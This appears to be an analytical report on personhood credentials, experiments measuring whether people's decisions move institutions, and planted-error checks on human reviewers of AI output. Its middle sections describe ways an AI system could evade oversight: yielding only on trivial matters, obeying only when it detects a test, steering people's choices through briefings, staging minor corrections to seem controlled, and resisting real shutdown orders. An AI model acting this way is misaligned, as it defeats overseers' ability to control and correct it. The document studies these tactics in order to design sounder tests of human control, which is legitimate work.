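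Suppose somebody wants to submit 10,000 false comments to a public consultation. If the website requires a puzzle for each comment and workers charge a fifth of a cent to solve one, the attacker pays $20. At the speeds Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured, free software on one laptop could solve the puzzles in about twelve days if the website didn't block it. If the website instead requires a personhood credential, and people rent theirs out for $20 each, the comments cost $200,000.

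The code that a website sends to a new user's phone falls between these two checks, and the price of getting past it has been measured. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of what sellers charge to receive such codes for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices of 10 cents in Britain, 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. In the month before national elections, the price rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, which suggests that political campaigns were buying codes.

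Listed prices can mislead because sellers' codes don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent.

The evidence on World ID prices is much thinner. In 2023, The Block relayed a Chinese news site's report that people in China were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. No BS Bitcoin's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China* quotes another report that put the lowest price at $20. The company replied that sellers had enrolled in person and then had the verified ID sent to a buyer's app. It reported "a few hundred instances", which can include only the cases it noticed.

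In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale from 50 cents, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. A screenshot does not show that anyone bought the accounts or that they worked.

| Evidence the website requires | Price per voice | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, paid worker (assumed price) | $0.002 | $20 |
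| Phone code, Britain | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Phone code, United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| World account, 2026 listing | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Phone code, Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Rented credential (assumed price) | $20 | $200,000 |
| World ID, 2023 report | $30 | $300,000 |

A price of $20 per credential would deter pranksters but not a company with tens of millions of dollars at stake. The price matters more for very large attacks. The 18 million comments of 2017 would have cost $360 million with rented credentials, compared with $36,000 with puzzles. An attacker would also have had to recruit 18 million people, any of whom might reveal the scheme, whereas a small team can solve puzzles indefinitely.

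However, attackers can spread the cost of a credential over many accounts. Each credential gives its holder one account on every participating website, so an attacker who uses a $20 credential on 50 sites pays 40 cents per account. The privacy protections help the attacker, because a website that bans an account can't use the nullifier to warn the others.

### Renting and coercion

Someone who rents out a credential will want to be paid at least as much as they lose by doing so. Adler and colleagues argue that this makes credentials expensive, because each person has only one and gives up its benefits by selling it. Their argument is plausible once people need a credential for many things, but less convincing for someone who enrolled for the free cryptocurrency and uses no service that requires the credential. Paying people to enrol may therefore increase the supply of cheap credentials.

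Holders can also keep their credential and hand over only an account they opened with it on a website they never use, which takes a few minutes. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this on a large scale wherever a website doesn't limit how many accounts a credential can verify. If the limit is one, each holder has only one account per website to sell.

Issuers can respond by checking regularly that the original person still has the credential. World's app, for example, can use the phone's camera to compare the user with the record from the Orb. A buyer then needs the seller to be available for each check. If sellers charged $1 per monthly check, 10,000 accounts would cost the buyer another $120,000 a year. The checks make renting more expensive, but they can't detect a seller who cooperates.

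A check that an account belongs to a person can't detect whether that person is acting out of fear. An employer, a relative or a local official could force people to enrol and hand over their accounts, at little cost per account. *SoK* (2023), a survey of identity systems, calls resistance to coercion highly relevant but hard to achieve technically. Researchers on electronic voting have proposed decoy credentials, which voters can give to whoever is threatening them. A decoy appears to work, but the system silently discards any vote cast with it. However, people need a private moment to obtain the real credential, and the system has to hide from vote buyers whether the votes they paid for were counted.

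### Corrupt issuers, exclusion and privacy

An issuer can add public keys for people who do not exist. Because the system hides which key belongs to whom, outsiders can't check the list by contacting the people on it. An issuer with 5 million genuine users could add 50,000 false ones and raise the total by only 1 per cent. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and a choice of issuers. An audit helps if the auditor can compare keys with enrolment records, but keeping such records weakens privacy. With several issuers, a website can at least drop one it no longer trusts.

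Every route can exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Biometric systems can reach many people without documents, and having several competing issuers makes it harder for any one of them to shut somebody out. Websites can make the credential optional, but if most users have one, readers may dismiss everyone else as bots, including people who had good reasons not to enrol.

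Iris scans raise a further privacy concern because people cannot replace their irises after a leak. The privacy group EPIC criticises paying people for the scans and quotes a worker near an Orb booth who said the money would help because life was hard. Authorities in Thailand and Germany have ordered World to delete iris records, according to ThreatCluster's *World Project Expands Human Verification Amid Scalper Bot Concerns*. World says that it encrypts the records so that it cannot read them, and that outsiders can inspect its software. Even if that is true, anyone inspecting the published code must still trust that each Orb runs it.

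### Banks, video calls and AI agents

In October 2026, World began offering its technology to banks. The package combines World's app, a check for Zoom video calls and a tool for AI agents called AgentKit, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). Participants who pass the Zoom check get a blue badge. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are among the first to adopt the technology, and that participating firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

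The badge is meant to show both that a participant is human and that they are who they claim to be, but an anonymous personhood credential shows only the first. A bank worried about a fake video of its finance director needs to identify the caller rather than count people, so it has to connect the credential to a name. That also changes what a fraudster has to do, because a credential rented from a stranger no longer works. The fraudster would have to get past the check on the director's own phone or deceive the director.

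When a user is known to be an AI agent, others may still want to know whether a person is behind it. Adler and colleagues suggest that the person could give the agent proof of this. A marketplace could then treat twenty agents with the same owner as one participant, which would stop a buyer from using them all to make low offers and lower a seller's expectations. If an agent broke the rules, the marketplace could ban its owner without learning their name.

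Someone can pass the check in the morning and leave an agent to post all day, so the credential is weaker evidence of the owner's involvement. A website that wants to hear from people themselves may not notice. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that verification should connect a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. For example, a phone could display the exact comment and require a face check before sending it. That would prove that the owner was present when the comment was sent, but an owner who approves a hundred comments a day may not read any of them.

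Suppose a consultation receives four comments, each with a valid credential. Ana wrote hers. Ben asked a chatbot for a draft and corrected it. Chloe told an agent months ago to answer every consultation for her, and she has never seen this one. Dev rented his account to a lobbying firm. The organisers receive the same kind of proof from all four. If the issuer did its job, they can conclude that four different people exist, but not that four people hold the opinions in the comments or have even read them.

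## Experiments on whether people's decisions move institutions

Officials can collect thousands of sincere comments from real people in a public consultation and still do what they had already planned. Finding out whether the comments changed anything requires comparing what the officials did with what they would have done if people had asked for something else.

### Why agreement does not show influence

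An institution can do what people want without listening to them, because the same event can shape both their wishes and its decisions. After a flood, voters want higher flood walls and engineers recommend building them. A government that listened only to the engineers would still appear to follow the voters, because people usually judge whether an institution listens by whether it does what they want.

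The institution may also have shaped the opinion. In Broockman and Butler's *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, American state legislators wrote to some of their constituents defending positions that those constituents had opposed in a survey. The letters moved opinion towards the legislators' positions, so legislators and voters agreed more even though no legislator had changed position.

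The best-known dispute about this kind of evidence concerns work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens gathered surveys on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy from 1981 to 2002. He estimated each proposal's support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether it took effect within four years. Proposals with more support from any of the three groups were more likely to take effect. This result was hard to interpret because the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support at the 90th percentile correlated at 0.84 with support at the 10th and 0.94 with support at the 50th.

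Gilens therefore looked only at proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among the 723 that divided rich and poor this way, success depended on support among the rich and was almost unrelated to support among the poor. In 2014, Gilens and Page used a different statistical method and again found that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Ordinary people often get the policies they want, but as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory", a phrase Gilens (2015) quotes in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*.

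*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) questioned whether data on groups with such similar preferences could support a claim about causes. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) identified a fault in Gilens's comparison of proposals on which rich and poor disagreed. Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence, then analysed them as Gilens had. The typical estimate of influence was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, close to Gilens's own estimates of 0.02 and 0.46.

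A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are equal numbers of four kinds of proposal.

| Who likes it more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

If an analyst sorts these proposals by support among the poor, the share adopted is 40 per cent at every level of support, so the poor seem to have no influence. If the analyst sorts them by support among the rich, the share adopted rises with support, from 30 to 40 to 50 per cent. One explanation is that only the rich have influence, and the share adopted is 15 percentage points plus half the percentage of the rich who support the proposal.

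But another explanation fits the table equally well. A proposal's chances could start at 10 per cent, rise by a quarter of a point for each percentage point of support in each group, and get a bonus of 10 points if the rich like it more than the poor do. The bonus might come from business groups or politicians who happen to favour the same proposals, rather than from the rich themselves. If this explanation is right, persuading another 20 per cent of the poor to support a proposal raises its chances by 5 points, whereas it has no effect if only the rich matter.

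Enns thinks Gilens's data cannot settle which group policy follows. He also simulated a government that followed only the rich, and even a corrected analysis made the poor appear about as influential as the rich. He therefore does not conclude that the poor have influence. In Gilens's data, policy matches the general public's views about as closely as it matches the positions of business groups, but this agreement does not show that the public influences policy.

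### Defining influence as a difference

The causal effect of a human decision is the difference between what the institution does when that decision is set one way and what it does when the decision is set the other way, with everything else unchanged. If *Y* stands for the outcome, then

effect = *Y*(decision is yes) − *Y*(decision is no)

If a council votes to close a street that the roads department would have closed anyway, the vote has no effect, even though the council gets what it wanted.

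Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same decision, so an interventional test sets many decisions at random and compares the average outcomes. As with the random prices in Kenya, neither a common cause nor the institution's own influence on people can then explain a systematic difference.

Researchers can seldom randomly assign how people vote, so they randomise something related, such as whether legislators know what their constituents think, whether constituents contact them, or who holds an office. They therefore measure the effect of that related factor rather than the effect of votes.

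### Experiments on legislators

In the summer of 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators their own districts' results. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

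Legislators talk to each other. If those with survey results passed them on, the other half would change their votes too, and the experiment would understate the effect. *Information Spillovers*, a 2014 reanalysis by Alexander Coppock, estimated that because of this sharing, the true effect was nearly twice as large as the experiment had found. Coppock withdrew that conclusion in a 2016 correction, after finding that a coding error had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. With the error fixed, there was too little evidence to say whether the information had spread.

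Daniel Bergan tested direct contact by working with a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition's software directed supporters' e-mails to a random selection from 120 state legislators. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) reports that the e-mails had a significant effect on two pivotal votes. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis of such campaigns, they raised support by 20 percentage points, with an average of only three e-mails per legislator. This is less surprising partly because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

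In 2011, Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment with 148 Michigan legislators and a bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and immediately connected anyone willing to ask their legislator to support it. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the treatment groups and none to the rest. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the calls raised support for the bill by 11 to 12 percentage points. More calls had no detectable further effect.

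Changing a legislator's vote often doesn't change the result, because most votes are not close. *Writing Your Representatives* combines these experiments with congressional voting records and estimates that changing one outcome would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in the US Congress. The estimates rest on many assumptions, but they show that messages can have a large effect on legislators' votes and only a small effect on laws.

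The e-mail result may also be out of date. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* observes that sending ten thousand e-mails now costs about as much as sending a hundred. Duplicate messages have filled legislators' inboxes, and staff have had to find new ways to interpret them. Some staff can still tell a form letter from a personal one, but language models could make that harder, as they did with cover letters.

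Other experiments have tested who gets access to officials. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. The donors were not famous or especially rich, and Kalla and Broockman suspect that large donors get access much more easily. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

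Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, found no effect in four experiments in which lobbyists gave legislators information about pending bills. In one experiment, a member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators. The staffer's briefings raised the share who publicly sponsored a bill by 4 percentage points, while briefings by the lobbyist, a disabled veteran with good contacts, had no measurable effect. A simple comparison put the staffer's effect above 10 points, but the staffer had, by chance, been assigned a different mix of bills.

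The unelected staffer's briefings influenced legislators. The same experiment could test an AI system that briefs legislators or sorts their mail, by randomly assigning some bills to the system and others to a person.

### Village councils in India

The strongest of these designs randomises who holds power. A 1993 amendment to India's constitution reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and officials chose the councils effectively at random. In a 2004 study, the economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared reserved and unreserved councils, using a sample of 265 in West Bengal and Rajasthan.

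The requests and complaints that men and women brought to the council were used to measure what each group wanted. In both states, women raised drinking water more often than men did. Villages in West Bengal where the council's leadership was reserved for women got about 24 new or repaired water facilities, compared with 15 in other villages. Under women leaders, roads were better in West Bengal, where women cared more about roads than men did, and worse in Rajasthan, where men cared more. The leaders' spending therefore followed the priorities of women in each state.

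This is close to a direct test of human control, since the councils spent real money differently depending on who was in charge. The spending is also hard to fake, because villagers can count the wells. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of a leader's decisions from those of other differences between leaders, such as experience in office.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose an institution does what people ask 60 per cent of the time, and would have done the same thing 50 per cent of the time if they had asked for the opposite. To detect that difference, a researcher needs the following number of decisions in each group:

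*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to the usual 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 decisions in each group.

| Rates to tell apart | Decisions in each group |
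|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 39,237 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. A bank that approves thousands of loans a week could run the 385-decision test in a day, but a board that makes 20 important decisions a year would need more than 38 years.

The experiments on legislators were small by this standard. In a simple comparison of two groups of 60, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so an estimate of 20 points is consistent with a true effect of 2 or 38. If the true effect were 10 points, only an estimate well above that would be statistically significant. Published estimates from small experiments therefore tend to be too large. The New Hampshire and Michigan results support each other, but the 20-point estimate probably overstates the effect of a few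 e-mails.

### Decisions too large and rare to test

A government may decide whether to go to war only a few times in a century. No responsible person would make that decision at random, and the occasions differ so much that averaging over them would mean little. The same applies to a company's decision to merge or an order to shut down an AI system that runs a power grid.

Drills are a partial substitute. If operators order a system to stop ten times and it stops every time, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than 26 per cent of the time. After 300 drills without a failure, that limit falls to 1 per cent. Both limits hold only if the system responds to a real order as it does to a drill, which is most doubtful when it has a lot to lose by stopping.

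Researchers could instead test the smaller steps that lead to a large decision, such as whether ministers see a critical report or whether a board gets time to discuss an alternative. These tests can show that people's objections get a hearing, but not that an objection would prevail when it matters.

### RAND's model of who can decide

The research organisation RAND has proposed measuring control through the structure of decision-making instead. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition. In the standard definition, a coalition is decisive over a choice if its members get the option they all prefer, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end this power.

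Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems. A committee that decides by majority vote shows what these measures can detect.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Those with only people | Those with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
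| Three people, after two leave | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

When two people leave the committee, fewer people share the power to decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. When AI systems take seats, which they call AI enfranchisement, the smallest groups that can make a decision stay the same size, but their membership changes. With two AI systems on the committee, the three people can still decide anything if they all agree. With three AI systems, the two remaining people need an AI system's vote to decide anything, while the AI systems together can make any decision without them.

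In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A dictator fits this description, so who is in the coalition matters as well as its size. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state: the AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many processes would be costly.

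The model's remaining pathway, agenda control, is harder to measure. Suppose an AI system reduces twenty options to two before five people vote. The committee looks exactly like the one in the table's first row, and any three members can still choose between the two finalists, but no coalition can choose any of the eighteen options the system removed. An analyst will notice this only by counting the discarded options, so either the system must keep a record of them or someone else must list them independently.

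The model also requires information about how the group makes decisions in practice. A constitution or company charter gives the official voting rule, but a committee may have a member whom nobody dares oppose. Whether a coalition is decisive depends on what would happen if its members wanted something different, but voting records show only what they did want. Testing every coalition is infeasible for larger groups, since a committee of 20 has more than a million.

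The model therefore helps clarify what to look for, but experiments are still needed. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments set minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions and that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect agency. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over.

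These figures are easier to collect than lists of decisive coalitions, but also easier to misread or fake. A falling override rate could mean that the AI's advice has improved or that people have stopped thinking about it. A system could also fake being under human control by occasionally recommending something slightly wrong and letting people correct it.

### Yielding on trivial matters

An optimizer can also appear controlled by giving way wherever it loses little. Suppose an institution makes 1,000 decisions a year, 950 trivial and 50 important. It does what people want on all the trivial ones and ignores them on the important ones. A test that samples decisions at random will show that people get their way 95 per cent of the time. But if an important decision matters 200 times as much as a trivial one, people control only about 9 per cent of what is at stake.

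A small sample may miss the problem. With 20 decisions drawn at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that none is important. Testers can prevent this by having outsiders rank the decisions by importance beforehand, drawing most of the sample from the top, and reporting the results for important and trivial decisions separately. To pass, the institution then has to give way on things it cares about, as an honest institution would anyway.

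This protects people only as far as the outsiders can tell what is important. An institution that understands its business better than they do can give up a prominent clause and keep the annex definition that determines who pays. The rarest decisions also remain untested. The published experiments have a similar weakness. The Michigan bill attracted little media attention, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Bergan expects constituents' calls to have less effect on prominent, polarising issues.

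### Yielding only while observed

If an institution can recognise a test, it can obey people during the test and ignore them the rest of the time. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 per cent of tests, mistakes 10 per cent of ordinary decisions for tests, and obeys people only when it suspects a test. It will follow people's decisions 90 per cent of the time in tests but only 10 per cent of the time in ordinary decisions.

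The best defence against manipulation is to use ordinary decisions as the test. When people are undecided between two acceptable options, they can choose by a secret lottery and submit the result as their decision. The request looks like any other, and an analyst can later compare the lottery's results with what the institution did. To pass, the institution must obey every request that might have come from a lottery, which could include most of its routine work.

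People will accept a lottery only when they don't much mind which option wins, so this method covers few of the decisions they care about most. It also depends on keeping the lottery records from the institution, which is difficult if the institution runs the computers. Even an institution that has always followed people's decisions might stop later, because it might obey them only while it needs their approval.

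### Shaping what people choose

An institution that can influence people's choices doesn't need to disobey them. If an AI system writes the briefings, selects the options and drafts the recommendation, people may freely choose what the system prefers. If an experiment randomly changed their final decisions, the institution would follow every one. The experiment would correctly show that people's decisions have a large causal effect, even though the system would otherwise determine them.

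To detect this, testers have to randomise an earlier step. They could randomly assign half of the decisions to the usual AI briefing and half to one by independent staff, then compare what people choose. They could also restore some discarded options at random and count how often people pick them. If people chose the system's preferred option 60 per cent of the time after its own briefing and 50 per cent after the independent one, testers would again need about 385 decisions in each group to detect the difference. An institution can then pass only by briefing people in a way that leaves them free to choose against it, at least on the decisions tested.

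A good briefing is supposed to change people's minds, so a difference shows that the briefing has influence, but not whether it informed people or misled them. To tell which, someone has to examine the arguments and facts in each version, and a capable system may be better at writing a misleading briefing than the examiner is at spotting one.

The comparison also needs independent briefings. If the staff use the same AI model for their research, both briefings may push people in the same direction, and the test will then show no difference. The same will happen if the system has been shaping opinion for years through news summaries, school materials and everyday advice, because people will arrive with the views it gave them. Randomly assigning the briefings cannot show what they would have wanted without the system's influence.

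## Planted errors as a check on human reviewers

Many rules require a person to approve a machine's decision before it takes effect, such as software's recommendation to refuse a loan or a welfare payment. Some reviewers study each case, and others rubber-stamp them all. If the software is usually right, both kinds of reviewer leave similar records, because careful reviewers also approve nearly everything.

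One way to tell real review from rubber-stamping is to slip in cases that a reviewer should reject and count the rejections. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post about tracking people's loss of influence to AI, suggests this test. Because the testers planted the errors, they can also count how many got through, as in the Homeland Security test with fake licences.

The testers also have to count the sound cases that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, and one who rejects a tenth of all cases at random will catch about a tenth of the planted errors. Reviewers show that they can tell good cases from bad only if they reject planted errors more often than sound cases.

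A reply to the post raises two problems. Testers will mostly plant errors that they expect and can easily construct. Institutions may also fail to act on the errors their reviewers find, because they fear liability or respond too slowly.

### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have planted false threats for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US aviation regulator introducing Threat Image Projection, or TIP. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. If the screener does, a message immediately explains that the threat was fictional.

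Many countries now require TIP. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 per cent of the false threats.

That figure may be too flattering. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's TIP images. The screeners judged that about 34 per cent showed an object in an impossible position, at an odd angle or in an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65 per cent of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with it in a bag. Screeners could raise their scores by looking for signs of editing instead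 of weapons.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners, compared with the 12 per cent implied by the TIP scores. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap does not measure how much TIP overstates screeners' performance. Outsiders cannot easily investigate this because the US government classifies its TIP results.

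### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of images that contained a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Their targets appear in well under 1 per cent of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

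Suppose these rates also held for people reviewing an AI system. If the system were wrong half the time, it would make 5,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the reviewer would miss 350. If it were wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would make 100 errors, and the reviewer would miss 30. The better system is much safer overall, but its reviewer misses about four times as large a share of the errors. A test in which half the cases are wrong would not reveal this higher miss rate.

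Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that planted targets also help when spread throughout the task. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of those Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had one, with feedback after each.

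Planting errors can therefore improve a review as well as measure it. But the score then reflects how reviewers perform when they expect errors fairly often, and they may do worse if the planting stops. Planting errors is also not always the best way to improve a review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with planted cases than with two people reading each scan.

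### People checking AI output

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent on six short tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

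In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they did not realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored videos and then saw an AI system's scores for the same videos. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the false scores and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They had already scored the videos themselves, so they were better prepared than a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first.

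Human review can work much better than this. According to *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Errors were common in those drafts, so the reviewers had good reason to look for them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, which may not show how people work in their own jobs.

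### What catching all 60 proves

Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors. If their true miss rate is *m*, and each error is an independent test, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − *m*)⁶⁰

A reviewer who misses 5 per cent of errors would get a perfect score about 4.6 per cent of the time, so a perfect score cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* successes and no failures. The earlier limit of 1 per cent after 300 successful shutdown drills follows the same rule.

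| Errors planted | Upper limit if the reviewer misses none | Upper limit if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

If a reviewer handles 40 cases a day and one in a hundred contains a planted error, it takes 150 working days to present even 60 planted errors, and the reviewer may get better or worse in that time. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but make the reviewer unusually alert.

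Testers could instead combine the results of several reviewers, but the average can hide one who approves everything. If 20 reviewers get three planted errors each, and 19 catch all of theirs while one catches none, the group still catches 95 per cent. For judging individual screeners, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends collecting enough results for a reliable estimate and using a large library of representative threats.

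### Errors unlike the planted ones

The rule of three treats the planted errors as a random sample of the errors that matter. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the machine's real errors resemble the planted ones. The reviewer may miss up to 5 per cent of those and all of the others, so the limit on the overall miss rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

Planting more errors of the same kind barely helps. Even if reviewers caught all of 3,000 planted errors, the limit would still be just over 20 per cent.

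In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter. The targets were very simple, so it is uncertain whether planting guns would help screeners find bombs.

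Omissions are especially easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, and in all seven cases Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in AI systems that check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Eight versions of these systems scored a note with added or altered content below its correct counterpart 79 to 94 per cent of the time. When the note had omissions instead, they did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50. Two methods first listed the facts and then checked each one. The better of them flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions.

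These results are for machines, but *For the record* suggests that people may also find omissions hard to spot. A tester who only changes figures would miss this weakness, and a tester who plants omissions can include only the ones they think of.

The choice of errors also affects the score. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in one task and 8 per cent in another. An institution that chose its own planted errors could pick easy ones and report a high score, so someone independent should choose them.

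### What a rubber-stamper can fake

Managers often judge reviewers by how many cases they decide and how long they spend on each. Time spent can be informative when reviewers aren't rewarded for it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But a reviewer who is rewarded for spending more time can leave each case open for an extra five minutes while doing something else.

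Suppose 1,000 cases include 60 planted errors. A careful reviewer catches 54 of them and rejects 26 other cases. Someone else writes a short script that waits for a random time and rejects 8 per cent of cases at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time per case | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Cases rejected | 80 | About 80 |
| Planted errors caught | 54 | About 5 |

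They differ only in the last row. To match it, the rubber-stamper would have to find out which cases are wrong, by reviewing them or getting somebody else to, so faking a review would take about as much work as doing one.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the catch rate can closely follow the amount of checking done. The study varied how many figures an AI reviewer could look up when checking drafts of financial results. The reviewer caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine.

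The protection disappears if reviewers can recognise the planted cases or get a list of them. A leaked list would let even the script score 60 out of 60.

### When an AI system helps the reviewer

A rubber-stamper could also score well by forwarding a strong AI assistant's objections without reading them. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But quality varies widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the strongest systems found 57 to 73 per cent of subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while the weakest found less than 5 per cent even of blatant ones.

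If the aim is to prevent wrong decisions, this may be acceptable, and the combined score is the right measure. In Dong and colleagues' study, the AI system noticed that a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, an error all 12 experts had missed. But if the aim is to show that people control the decisions, testers have to find out what the person adds.

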